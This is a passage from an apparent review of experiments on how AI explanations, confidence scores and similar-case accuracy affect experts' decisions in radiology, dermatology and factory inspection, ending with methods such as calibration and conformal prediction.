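Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that an explanation can raise accuracy almost entirely by making people agree more. The 240 participants, who were ordinary car buyers rather than professionals, judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with written reasons for each verdict.

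Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The two rates add up to 111.6 in the first group and 112.8 in the second, so the second group was barely better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was correct on 75% of the cars, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with it.

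Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. But when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were hidden. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed made no difference. Experts might respond differently, but the result is a good reason to test any screen that shows several signals from the same model as if they confirmed each other.

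Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't necessarily help people decide better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

A team could also compare explained advice with a procedure that gives no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments to see what would happen if a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person decided when they disagreed. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

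Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, each of two experts is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. The procedure would be right in 82.6% of cases, slightly more than the 81.6% in the invented trial, but it would need the second expert in 38% of cases. Experts and models are also often wrong on the same cases, which would reduce the benefit.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

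The strongest evidence that explanations can help experts comes from two randomized trials in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Every participant saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heat map. In the first trial, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one.

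Most of the images were normal, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of people's accuracy on the normal images and their accuracy on the abnormal ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
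| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat map helped the factory workers accept more of the model's correct predictions and catch more of its wrong ones. They took no longer with it, at about five seconds per image, and their balanced accuracy was slightly above the 95.6% that the model achieved by itself.

The model's published scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the finding that heat maps helped workers catch errors is based on five images. A different set of errors, such as defects that the heat map failed to highlight, might have given a different result.

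The radiologists gained less, and they overrode fewer of the model's errors when they had the heat map. The size of that drop is uncertain because, here too, the scores imply only five errors. Radiologists with the heat map and those without it both found 90.4% of lesions. The improvement came from normal X-rays, which they correctly cleared about 77% of the time with the heat map and 68% without it.

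Balanced accuracy also makes the radiologists look slightly better than the model, which scored 82.2%. The model missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised three false alarms, while the average radiologist with a heat map missed 0.7 and raised about ten. The radiologists' result is better only if a missed lesion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. Lesions are also less common in ordinary practice than they were in the trial, so false alarms would make up more of the errors. A hospital should judge such a result by the weight its own requirement gives each kind of error, as well as by accuracy.

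### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written AI explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI images and typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

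The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. They were right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Some of the radiologists' advantage may therefore have come from better advice.

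Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step group still did better. When they looked only at cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, but in those cases the groups also received advice of different quality.

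When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, so the step-by-step reasons don't seem to have made errors easier to catch. With the list, they followed the wrong first diagnosis 80.0% of the time, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. However, there were few cases with wrong advice, and they weren't the same in each group.

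The radiologists found all three forms about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the differences in accuracy. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A cleaner trial would keep the diagnosis for each case the same and change only the accompanying text.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A correct prediction can come with a misleading explanation. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports two experiments on this, with 60 people from a university's participant pool. They inspected pictures of chocolate molds, each holding 81 bars, for a single small fault. A simulated AI always told them whether the mold was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

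The table shows how often the 30 people in the second experiment made the wrong decision:

| Type of picture | Share of pictures | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with the box on it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, with the box somewhere else | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault that the AI missed | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, and the AI was right | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
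| No fault, but the AI reported one | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% across all the pictures. But if each of the five types had been equally common, the error rate would have been about 23% with or without the boxes, so the benefit depended on how often the box was in the right place.

In the second row, the AI was right that the mold was faulty, so people would have made no errors if they had believed it. Instead, many looked inside the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the mold was fine. Eye tracking in the first experiment supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent 0.7 seconds searching the rest of the mold, compared with 1.2 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the real fault less often.

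Trained inspectors might search more thoroughly, but a factory should still measure how often its highlights miss the fault and include enough of those cases in its trial. Sorting cases only by whether the prediction was right would hide these misses, because the highlight can be in the wrong place even when the prediction is right.

### What the successful trials share

Müller's review helps explain why the results vary so much. Of the 68 studies it covers, 47 compared showing people a heat map with showing them no explanation. Twenty-six of these found a benefit in at least some conditions, 33 found no effect in some, and 14 found harm in some. The counts overlap because a study can report more than one of these results, so they don't show how often heat maps help. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

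Most of the convincing benefits came from tasks in which people needed to know where to look. Heat maps helped people notice that a model was relying on the wrong part of an image, and they helped novices learn to tell similar species apart. They didn't help people estimate ages from photographs of faces. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to work out an age from wrinkles. Heat maps also usually didn't help medical experts classify images. Some apparent successes in image classification came from comparing people with random guessing.

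The Siemens task suited a heat map. The worker had to find a missing, wrong or faulty component, and the screen showed a faultless board for comparison. Once the heat map highlighted a spot, the worker could check it in seconds, as Fok and Weld's theory of verification would predict. A radiologist, by contrast, may look at a highlighted patch of lung and still not know whether it is a lesion. This could explain why the heat maps helped the factory workers catch errors but didn't help the radiologists do so, although the two trials differed in other ways.

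A team can estimate how much an explanation might help before recruiting participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzed two earlier experiments this way. Explanations helped people detect deceptive text. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already work out from the text and the prediction.

Success in a trial may also not carry over to daily work. Only four of the 51 studies in the medical imaging review tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses. Another, at three medical centers, found a significant improvement. A hospital that introduces an explanation after a successful trial should therefore keep measuring how often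 its physicians follow correct predictions and override wrong ones, especially after an update to the model or a change in its patients.

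## Recognising false comfort

An explanation gives false comfort when it makes an expert more willing to act on a prediction but no better at judging whether the prediction is right. A team can test for this with a controlled trial. If it hasn't run one, it can still look for warning signs, and the experiments below suggest several.

### Heat maps that don't expose a biased model

A main reason to show an explanation is that it might expose a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested whether heat maps do this in a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with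 explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points alone and by 4.4 points with heat maps of the chest X-rays. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but Healthcare Dive reports that they recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

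At face value, the heat maps added 1.5 points when the model was sound and 2.3 when it was biased, so the clinicians gained a similarly small amount whether or not the map contained a warning. To use the warning, they would have had to notice that the highlight was on bone, connect thin bone with old age, and conclude that the model was basing its predictions on age. Nearly 67% of them didn't know that a model could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for one.

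A team can check whether a heat map gives false comfort by asking a few clinicians what they think the model relied on. If the map highlights a rib and they describe the pneumonia, the map is reassuring them without informing them. The hospital also shouldn't rely on clinicians to find bias, because someone who sees one patient at a time can't tell that nearly everyone over 80 gets a high score. The hospital can check for this by comparing how often the model raises false alarms for patients above and below that age.

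### More confidence without better diagnoses

In their dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues compared four screens. One showed the AI's prediction with a confidence score. Each of the others added one type of explanation: a heat map, similar past images, or reasons written by a language model. The 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

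Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Of the four screens, the bare prediction raised accuracy the most, by 25.8 points, and the language model's written reasons raised it the least, by 17.7, though the 8.1-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). But the physicians' confidence rose significantly only with the heat map, by 2.8 points, and with the written reasons, by 3.5.

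That extra confidence was partly justified, because the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Explanations can also raise both confidence and accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that confidence and trust were higher with explanations than with plain AI, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. A team should therefore measure confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, because confidence that rises just as much when the expert is wrong is a warning sign.

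The 623 lay participants had an easier task, which was to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they saw the AI's advice:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar past images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

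Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The similar images always had the same label as the prediction, a weakness described earlier. The written reasons rarely mentioned features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written reasons were its uneven shape, color and border. Someone could find those features in the photograph and still be wrong about the diagnosis, because some harmless moles have them too.

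A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and Zewe report main results that match these.

### Agreeing sooner, checking no more

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was usually wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the region that supported the advice. Others saw a prototype, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

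When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with prototypes. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes led physicians to agree with the advice sooner, including when it was wrong. Yet the physicians didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful with boxes, or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

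With boxes, the experts spent an average of 19.0 seconds on right advice and 19.6 seconds on wrong advice. If they were noticing problems, they would probably have slowed down for the wrong advice. Once a hospital knows its patients' final diagnoses, it can check its screen logs for similar times on right and wrong advice.

The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation. Radiologists made the boxes and chose the prototypes, so both may have looked more convincing than the output of a real explanation method.

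### More detail, lower accuracy

Designers can also get false comfort from assuming that a fuller explanation must be better. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested this assumption with 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*. The clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, in sets of ten, and each new set came with more information from an AI that was 81% accurate. When they saw only the AI's classification, they classified about 74% of the images correctly.

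| Added to the screen | Accuracy compared with the classification alone |
|---|---|
| Probability of each class | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| Probabilities and the tumor's location | −7.3 points |
| Probabilities and location, with areas of high and low confidence | −6.8 points |

The clinicians found the fullest version harder to understand than the bare classification and took longer over it. They agreed with it slightly less often, and their trust in it didn't change significantly. That looks more like confusion than misplaced trust. However, everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later sets could also explain the drop in agreement.

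Confidence scores can do more direct harm. A companion study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), found that high scores raised trust and overreliance and lowered accuracy. If an added layer of detail slows experts down without improving their decisions, the team should remove it or move it behind a click.

### When patients seem to confirm the AI

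Experience with a system can fail to correct experts' misplaced trust if following its advice keeps them from seeing the evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give them an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

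In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did not help them recover.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
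| Useless drug: rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. With the useful drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. They therefore saw about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second. Treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups, but physicians could see this only by comparing recovery rates instead of counting recoveries.

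The physicians saw no explanations, and because the disease was invented, they had no knowledge to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may be reasonable in that position, but they argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug.

In the first experiment, physicians' views of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how far the labels swayed their treatment. A survey about trust may therefore miss the people most at risk. A better warning sign is staff who defend a system by recalling the times they followed it and the patient recovered. The hospital should also compare those cases with similar ones in which physicians went against the advice.

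### Deferring to a chain of thought

A chain of thought can be reassuring because it reads like a person working through a problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this makes it easier for people to hand their judgment over to a model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem capable of reasoning. Seeming able to reason isn't enough to make people defer, since few would let just anyone who can reason calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do.

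The reasons a model gives can replace the expert's own weighing of the evidence. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". An expert who says this mistakes a possible error for proof of the model's superior knowledge.

They also warn that people may generalize too far from a model's success. A model that detects pneumonia well may be poor at detecting rarer diseases, but someone who thinks of it as a good reasoner may expect it to be good at both.

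Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and this conclusion goes further than the evidence. Written reasons can be unfaithful, but a lawyer can still look up a ruling they cite. The physicians in the dermatology experiment were also better at judging when they were right if they had written reasons than if they had no AI. The paper is more convincing on the narrower point that even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject that answer, as with the clinicians who saw heat maps of biased models.

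### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how some of the devices worked and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, but the drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

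A chart of feature contributions can lead to a similar mistake, because it lists the inputs but doesn't show how the model combines them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which 147 people with no technical background used SHAP explanations of single predictions to work out how a model behaved overall. After the researchers tested their understanding, the participants felt they understood the model less well than they had before. Experts may be vulnerable too, since the ophthalmologists in the last section also overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

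Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that incomplete explanations inflate people's confidence because they have to fill in the gaps with their imagination. A shorter summary of a model's reasoning could therefore feel clearer while containing less information.

A team can test for the illusion by asking experts to predict the model's output for a changed case. The sepsis patient in the first section had an output of 45%, and raised lactate contributed 12.5 points. A physician who thinks the chart is a list of separate effects will expect 32.5% with normal lactate, but the model gives 26%. If most physicians say they understand the chart and then answer 32.5%, they have taken false comfort from it.

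### Why experts resisted some errors and not others

In the dermatology experiment, wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. This is weak support for Xu's plausible view that clinicians check the AI against what they already know. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure study started at 73%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

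The comparison with 320 medical students on the same dermatology task is better evidence. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. So expertise probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because wrong advice still misled many radiologists reading chest X-rays, a task in their own field.

The experiments also differ in whether the experts had to produce their own answer. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians typed in their diagnoses, and half of them did so before seeing the AI's. In the chest X-ray experiment, the physicians looked at the image first but didn't have to record anything, and they could accept the AI's wording unchanged.

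Experts also need knowledge relevant to the particular error. Physicians know nothing about an invented disease, and their knowledge of pneumonia won't reveal a model's bias against a whole age group when they see only a few patients. The experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can suggest these reasons but can't prove them.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first, and counted the physicians who were "fully deferential", meaning they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. When the AI's answer came with written reasons, showing it first raised the share of fully deferential physicians by 19 percentage points.

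The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight groups of about 19, so the 19-point difference amounts to only about four people. The measure also counts some physicians who weren't deferring to the AI. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 75% chance of getting all of those cases wrong. The order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy over all the cases.

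It is still worth trying to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's, because this takes only seconds and the apartment-price experiments described earlier also suggest that it helps. Experts should record their answer, because the chest X-ray experiment suggests that just looking at the case first may not be enough. Zewe also reports a suggestion that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider.

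*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the screen showed sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

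People can treat a source as a sign of quality without opening it. Lack and colleagues cite research in which even random citations raised trust, and another study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source. A hospital or law firm should therefore show the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim. Software should also flag contradictions, such as "lactate is raised" in one line and "lactate is normal" in another, because experts may miss them. Lack and colleagues also cite a study of conflicting explanations in which many participants did not notice the conflict.

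A general warning may help as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this in a simulated diagnosis task with invented diseases and tissue samples, and found that warnings reduced how much people picked up the AI's bias. A warning is easy to add, but it doesn't help a physician tell which prediction is wrong.

Evidence against the prediction is more specific. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave participants evidence for and against each possible answer. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when they got a recommendation, but they also rejected slightly more right answers.

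For the sepsis patient, a clean wound and a clear chest would count against an infection. The model doesn't use either finding, so the screen should present them as things to check, not as part of the model's reasoning. The hospital should also measure how often physicians who see this evidence dismiss a real case.

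## Deciding what to show when no deep explanation is available

A team may find that no deep explanation of its model passes the tests, or that the only one that passes makes experts more confident without improving their decisions. The hospital still has to decide whether physicians can rely on the model's prediction and what to show with it.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Doctors rely on some drugs that nobody fully understands. Scientists have competing explanations of how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, but randomized trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that AI should be held to the same standard. In a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), they call for rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible, instead of explanations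 of individual predictions.

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes a passage in which he says that medical knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, and that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. For example, breast cancer surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible because a plausible theory predicted that this would lead to fewer recurrences, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

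Some authors have suggested that putting explainability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The charge applies only if the readable model is less accurate.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that physicians can justifiably believe a result if it comes from a reliable process. They count checks against known answers, tests of robustness, a history of successful use and expert judgment as evidence of reliability. They also point out that a program that explains a complex model may be just as hard to examine as the model. This objection is strong against heat maps but weak against counterfactuals, which are easy to check.

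Durán and Jongsma don't think an algorithm's reliability is enough to decide what to do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first.

### How far the objections reach

One objection is that a model's accuracy describes a large group, while the physician has to treat one patient. Its accuracy on similar patients is more relevant but is still an average. Drug trials have the same limitation. A list of feature contributions doesn't remove it, because the list doesn't show how likely this prediction is to be wrong.

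Another objection is that the people affected deserve reasons. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else could contest an out-of-date input but not an accuracy rate. Reliability also can't satisfy the legal duties, described earlier, to explain a refused loan. I find this objection decisive for such decisions, but it doesn't apply to deciding whether a pump needs a new bearing.

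Testing can also miss faults that appear later. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that rightly rates cancers as more serious in a district with a toxic factory. Once the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may lead to unnecessary surgery. They argue that only randomized trials would reveal this overtreatment. They also note that, unlike aspirin, which always works in the same way, many algorithms change as they receive new data.

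An explanation that listed the patient's district could prompt a question about the factory, but only from someone who knew that it had closed. Heat maps of biased models gave clinicians a similar clue, and most didn't benefit from it. This objection therefore supports explaining the model to its maintainers and testing it repeatedly more than showing an explanation on every screen. The comparison with medicine also favors repeated testing. As an interviewee told MIT News in 2024, manufacturers repair MRI machines that lose their calibration, and approved drugs remain under surveillance after they go on sale.

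A reliability figure also depends on how the model was tested. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47, depending on which scores the researchers counted. Tested reliability is a good reason to rely on a prediction if the test used recent, similar patients and only the information available when the physician had to decide.

### A probability and a record on similar cases

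The simplest thing to show is a probability that the hospital has checked against past patients. Suppose 400 past patients had model outputs close to 45%, and 100 of them had sepsis. For a new patient with a similar output, the screen should show 25%, which is below the hospital's 30% threshold for treatment. Calibration isn't enough by itself, though. If 5% of patients on the ward develop sepsis, a model that outputs 5% for everyone is calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk.

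Some models give only an answer, such as "pneumonia". Suppose one was right in 9,000 of 10,000 past cases (90%), but in only 150 of the 200 cases most like the new one (75%). The expert should see the 75% figure rather than the overall one. The weak group is easy to overlook because it barely affects overall accuracy. Without those 200 cases, the model's accuracy would be 90.3%.

The usual margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is:

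1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

The screen can show "right in 150 of 200 similar cases (75%, give or take 6 points)". A range calculated this way will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With 15 right out of 20, the figure would still be 75%, but the margin would be 19 points. Defining "similar" more narrowly makes the record more relevant but widens the margin, because fewer cases qualify.

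The team should fix that definition before looking at the results, or it could choose whichever group makes the model look most accurate. It should use only cases that were not used in training and where the model gave the same answer as for the new case. A model might be right 95% of the time when it outputs "no pneumonia" and 60% of the time when it outputs "pneumonia", and an average of the two would mislead the physician in both situations.

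### A set of answers with a known error rate

Conformal prediction gives the expert a set of possible answers, built so that the set includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This example uses 19 past patients with known diagnoses, none of them from the training data:

1. For each patient, the program subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability.
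2. It sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest. Suppose this is 0.80.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives the new patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for chronic lung disease and 5% for anything else, the screen shows "pneumonia or heart failure".

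The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 19. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. For *n* past cases and an error rate of α, the program uses the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be longer.

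But the 90% is an average over all patients. If the sets include the right answer for 95% of younger patients but only 70% of older ones, and a fifth of the patients are older, the overall rate is still 90%. The hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past cases. The screen should also display a warning that about one set in ten will miss the right answer, because people may assume a list is complete, as the radiologists in the GPT-4 trial perhaps did.

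### Unfamiliar cases, declining to answer and further tests

These figures can't be trusted for a patient unlike those in the records. Software can measure how far a new case is from the nearest training cases and show a warning if the distance is greater than for 99% of past cases. This could catch a child's X-ray sent to a model for adults. It wouldn't detect a change like the factory closing, because the patients' records would look the same as before. The hospital can discover that kind of change only by following what happens to new patients.

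The system can also decline to answer, but this helps only if experts do better than the model on the cases it declines. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but in only 130 of the 200 where it is least certain. If it declines those 200, it is right in 770 of the remaining 800, or 96%, but someone still has to decide the other 200. The total rises to 920 if physicians get 150 of them right, but falls to 890 if they get only 120 right.

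A confirmatory test is often the best addition to an unexplained prediction. The pneumonia prediction is right in 75% of similar cases, which gives odds of 3 to 1. If a test is positive for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9, giving a probability of 96%, and a negative result divides them by 9, giving 25%. If the threshold for treatment is 30%, the test result determines whether to treat. This calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of the model's, which may not be true of a second program that reads the same X-ray, because it may make the same mistake.

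### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing clinicians how well an AI did on similar past cases. It relies on an experiment that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. In the experiment, 272 members of the US public judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's predictions were correct for 32 of the 40 people in the main task.

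The researchers chose its eight wrong answers so that the confidence score and the similar-case accuracy were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The last two columns show how the odds of following a wrong answer changed compared with showing the answer alone.

| Shown to participants | Correct decisions | Wrong answer, low figure | Wrong answer, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
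| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| AI's answer alone | 79.0% | | |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing overall accuracy probably didn't help because people can't tell which answers to doubt when they see the same 80% figure on every case.

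In Gurney and colleagues' study, people followed the AI's confident wrong answers more often with the similar-case figure than without it. The increase was smaller than with confidence scores, but the difference between the two formats was not significant. These detailed results don't support the researchers' description of the figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

The participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which rarely happens on a ward. The experiment is a reason to try showing clinicians the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but it doesn't establish that doing so will help them.

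### Radiologists who had good probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals can misuse even good probabilities. In its experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

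The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

The average hides two opposite effects. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, using a model of how each radiologist combined the evidence:

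log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The best fit was *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

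Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance that a patient has the condition. The AI also outputs 50%, because of the same shadow. Its output adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 50%. But a radiologist who treats the output as a separate finding will count the shadow twice. At full weight, this would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the estimate to 80%. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate rises to 59%.

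The AI was an academic model from 2019 that used only the image, and today's models may be more accurate. A more accurate model wouldn't by itself stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice. A label such as "based only on this X-ray" might help, but these radiologists already knew that the AI used only the image. A hospital would therefore have to test whether the label helps.

### When not to show the prediction

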